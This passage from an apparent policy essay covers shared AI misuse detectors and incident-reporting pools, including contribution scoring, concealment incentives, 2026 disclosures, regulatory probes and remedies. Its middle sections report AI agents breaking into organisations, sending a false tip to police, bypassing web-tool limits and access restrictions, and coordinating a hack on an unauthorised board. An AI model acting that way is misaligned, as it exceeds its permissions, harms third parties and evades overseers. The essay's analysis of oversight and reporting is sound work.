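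|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 41.3 |
| B | 34 | 32.3 |
| C | 64 | 10.3 |

The Shapley values add up to 84, so the developers could use them to divide income. If they sold the joint detector for $252,000, A would receive $124,000, B $97,000 and C $31,000.

C might also see little reason to contribute. If A and B gave it their detector without asking for a contribution in return, C would catch 80 attacks. It could then train its copy further on its own prompts and perhaps reach 84 without sharing any of them. A and B could reason the same way, and if none of them contributed, there would be no joint detector.

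### Scoring contributions that nobody can see

An exact Shapley value requires a separate model for every possible group of contributors. That means 7 models for three developers, 63 for six and 1,023 for MELLODDY's ten companies. Retraining a small detector 63 times is practical, but in a group of two, secure aggregation cannot hide the members' updates from each other.

A score called leave-one-out takes less computation because it needs only the ordinary training run. Each developer removes its own update from the joint model and measures how much worse the model gets. In the example, A scores 26, B 18 and C 4. These add up to only 48 because when two developers' data cover the same attack, neither gets credit for it. Each developer has to report its own score, since nobody else can see its update.

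*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) proposes two better scores that work with secure aggregation. The first averages each developer's leave-one-out score with what its update achieves alone, then rescales the averages to add up to the joint model's score. A's average is (26 + 60)/2 = 43. After rescaling, the three scores are 40.6, 32.1 and 11.3, close to the Shapley values. But C could raise its score to 18.7 by falsely reporting that the joint detector would catch only 60 attacks without its data, when the true figure is 80.

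The second method calculates each developer's score from the other developers' reports. It gives A 31.4, B 29.1 and C 23.4, which ranks them correctly but scores C far too high. C can no longer inflate its own score directly, but if it halved the figures it reports for A and B, the rescaling would lift its score to 30.1, ahead of A's. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that participants could lower their rivals' scores this way, and suggest using the median report to limit the damage. With three developers the median would not help, because each score depends on only two reports.

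In experiments with nine simulated participants and four image datasets, both methods ranked the participants much as an approximate Shapley value did. Agreement ranged from 0.89 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for leave-one-out.

All these scores need a common test set, which every participant could see in these experiments. AI developers could train on the test attacks to improve their scores. A developer that contributes a rare and dangerous attack would get no credit if the test set had nothing like it. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (2022) describes a partial remedy, in which every organisation supplies some of the test data and a server, possibly helped by a second one, calculates the scores under encryption.

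### Vetting, restricted access and payment

Drug companies have mostly used simpler remedies. Eli Lilly vets applicants to TuneLab, partly to avoid unbalanced participation. Oldenhof and colleagues report that MELLODDY's platform could limit a shared head to the companies that contributed results to it. Such rules keep out firms that contribute nothing, but C could satisfy them by contributing a few hundred old prompts.

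Payments can correct the rest of the imbalance. Together, the three developers catch 122 more attacks, which is about 40.7 each if they share the benefit equally. If each values catching one more attack at $3,000, C would pay A $50,000 and B $20,000 to equalize the benefit. C would still be much better off than if it worked alone.

The price would have to depend on quality, because a developer paid by the prompt could have a language model write thousands of paraphrases of the same attack. An assay result takes more work to fake, and a drug company needs a good joint model for its own research.

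A may also accept an unequal bargain to protect itself. If someone uses C's model to do serious harm, new regulations will probably apply to A as well.

### Why leaving out an incident costs so little

The argument that a drug company would only hurt itself by submitting bad data also applies fairly well to a misuse detector. A developer that withholds its red-teaming prompts gets a detector that is worse at catching the attacks it faces.

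The incentive to contribute fails for incident reports. A developer already knows what went wrong in its own accident, so it learns nothing from its own report. It can withhold that report, read all the others, and avoid the lawsuits, regulators' questions and bad press that sharing it might bring.

Its choice depends roughly on three quantities. Let H be the cost of reporting an incident, q the chance that the incident will come out anyway, and K the cost if it comes out after the company has hidden it. A company that cares only about its own costs will report if

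H < qK

If reporting costs a company $10 million and a discovered cover-up costs it $30 million, it will report only when the chance of discovery is above one in three.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Anthropic has repeatedly disclosed incidents that nobody else had noticed, though by that reasoning it should have kept quiet. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false murder tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In July, neither of the two hacked organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the break-in.

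In the October report, Anthropic also described much less dramatic behaviour, such as Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic said all the cases had minimal real-world impact. OpenAI had disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September.

A company may disclose such things because it values openness or wants a reputation for it. It may also expect an employee or an investigator to reveal them eventually. But disclosure can draw criticism. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports criticism of Anthropic's two-month delay. A developer that kept a similar incident secret would have avoided that criticism. Nobody can count the incidents that companies have hidden, so these disclosures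 are evidence only that some companies sometimes report voluntarily.

They also show that a company can give an incomplete account without meaning to. Anthropic began its July search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and had found three break-ins by the next day. SecurityWeek reports that the search missed a separate batch of transcripts. Anthropic came across that batch in August while preparing material for METR, the non-profit evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

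Anthropic also changed its judgement of the incidents. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and listed several ways they differed from OpenAI's. In September it described Claude's actions as misaligned, though within a narrow scope. A pool built from each company's first explanation would have contained the wrong number of incidents and a more lenient account of their cause.

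### Investigators can ask for the files

In summer 2026, the FTC began investigating whether AI companies had broken consumer protection law. The investigation came amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). In October, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to reporting cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

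An outside body's files may not be safe from investigators either. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that the FTC also planned to request information from METR. Such investigations can lead to civil penalties, although the FTC has not announced any finding of wrongdoing. A central archive of every developer's accidents would be an obvious place for investigators and plaintiffs to look. Brinsa's *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026) argues that incident logs are already starting to look like evidence under this scrutiny.

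The investigation gives companies reasons both to withhold incidents and to report them. It raises H, because a written report could help build a case against the company that wrote it. It also raises q and K, because a subpoena can uncover a hidden incident, and a company that has advertised its safety may then look deceptive. Anthropic published its October report nine days after the FTC confirmed the investigation, so the legal risk did not deter it and may even have been a reason to publish first.

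### The dismissals at OpenAI

Companies share information through individual employees, who need to know what they may tell outsiders. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026, describes agents coordinating a hack over several days on an unauthorised message board. The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links them to the investigation of the break-in.

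OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had shared.

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired deny wrongdoing. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes their letter as saying that Balesni, who was doing "cross-company work" on ensuring AI systems can still be monitored, removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

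In the letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the fired researchers worried that OpenAI's statements had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI let METR investigate and publish a detailed report, which seems inconsistent with a general policy of concealment. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions. Written rules about what staff may share, and with whom, would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who share information.

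### Making honest reports more likely

A remedy can make reporting cheaper, make hidden incidents easier to find, or make hiding them more expensive.

**Legal protection** makes reporting less risky. A law could stop regulators and plaintiffs from using a report against the company that filed it, but let them prove the same facts from other records, so that victims could still sue.

Lawmakers would need to choose the deadline for such protection carefully. Pilots are protected only if they report within ten days. If AI developers had ten days from the date of an accident, Anthropic would have missed the deadline for its April break-ins by months. Counting from the date of discovery instead would give developers a reason not to look for accidents. The law could solve this by protecting only companies that search their transcripts regularly.

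Pilots also file their own reports, so an airline cannot withhold what its crew wants to report. AI engineers could report to a neutral body in a similar way, but they would need protection from dismissal as well as from regulators.

**Audits** raise the chance of discovery. Preparing for METR's review led Anthropic to find the transcripts it had missed, before METR had found anything. But auditors would need to search whole archives. The three break-ins Anthropic found in July involved only six of its 141,006 test runs, so someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

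Developers could still delete transcripts or never record them, so they would need to be required to keep records. They could also send an auditor a hash of each day's log so that the auditor could detect any later change. The auditor would also need the right to return, because a company could otherwise cancel the audit when the results became awkward.

Reciprocal access works better against free-riding than against concealment. A developer could submit 50 trivial incidents, leave out one serious one and keep its membership, while a company with nothing to report might lose its access. Cutting off a member that contributed little would also endanger that member's users, so a pool should send urgent warnings to everyone, even if it reserves detailed test data for contributors.

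**Compulsory reporting** makes hiding an incident riskier. It also reduces the competitive disadvantage of honesty, because rivals have to make the same admissions. But existing reporting laws mostly cover serious harm, so they leave out many near misses that developers could learn from. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that very broad definitions could bury important reports among trivial ones, and that short deadlines can produce unreliable accounts. Anthropic's July report supports the second warning, because correcting its incident count and its assessment of Claude's behaviour took another six weeks. A quick first report is still useful if the company can correct it later without a penalty.

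Legal protection and audits work best together. Legal protection alone would reward companies for reporting whatever they chose, and audits alone would give them a reason to keep fewer records. Aviation protects people who report mistakes but has separate rules for accidents and crimes. A similar system for AI would require companies to report serious harm, protect voluntary reports of near misses, and let auditors check the records behind both.

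### Who should run the pool?

MELLODDY's operator added up numbers that it could not read, and it did not have to judge anyone's conduct. Someone who handles AI incidents would have to read embarrassing accounts, ask for missing details and decide which rivals need a warning.

| Possible operator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members already share through it | It answers to the companies it would have to question |
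| METR | It has experience with developers' confidential records | It relies on their permission, and investigators may want its files |
| A regulator | It could demand missing reports | Companies would fear penalties |
| A public body with no power to punish | Companies could be frank with it, as pilots are with NASA | It would need a legal guarantee that its files stay confidential |

The last option looks best for written incident reports, provided Congress supplies the guarantee. Without it, a subpoena might force the operator to disclose reports it had promised to keep confidential. The Forum could continue to handle jailbreaks and attacks by outsiders, about which members have less to hide from one another.

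Developers could use secure aggregation for their incident counts, so the operator would have only a total to hand over to investigators. Investigators could still demand each developer's own records, but a single request to the operator would not reveal every developer's count.

### Who would be left out?

The example of the three detectors also shows why leading developers might exclude small ones. Without C, A and B still catch 80 attacks, only 4 fewer than with it. But C catches 20 instead of 84, so its users bear the risk, and the public may lose a good deal.

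The Frontier Model Forum says it began with its six members because they are at the frontier and work most directly on solutions. It also wants to distribute safety tools more widely. Giving small developers a finished detector would achieve much of the benefit without requiring a large contribution from them. The leading companies would have to accept some free-riding and to keep the detector's training prompts private.

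Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, never see most of what their users do, so they have fewer incidents to report. Users can also switch off a detector that runs alongside the model. These developers could still use pooled red-teaming data before release to make the model itself refuse dangerous requests. Publishing weights need not rule out membership in the Forum, since Meta has published weights and is a member.

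Chinese developers would be the hardest to include. American companies already use the Forum to share signs that others are copying their models, and they suspect Chinese firms in particular. They are unlikely to give those firms the patterns they use to detect copying, or a collection of new jailbreaks that work. Yet people around the world use Chinese models, and an accident with one could harm people anywhere.

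Separate levels of access would reduce the conflict. Details of attacks could stay within a small, vetted group, while a neutral body published lessons from accidents for everyone. A developer in Hangzhou could then learn to check whether its test instructions prohibit submitting forms, without learning how its American rivals catch people copying their models.
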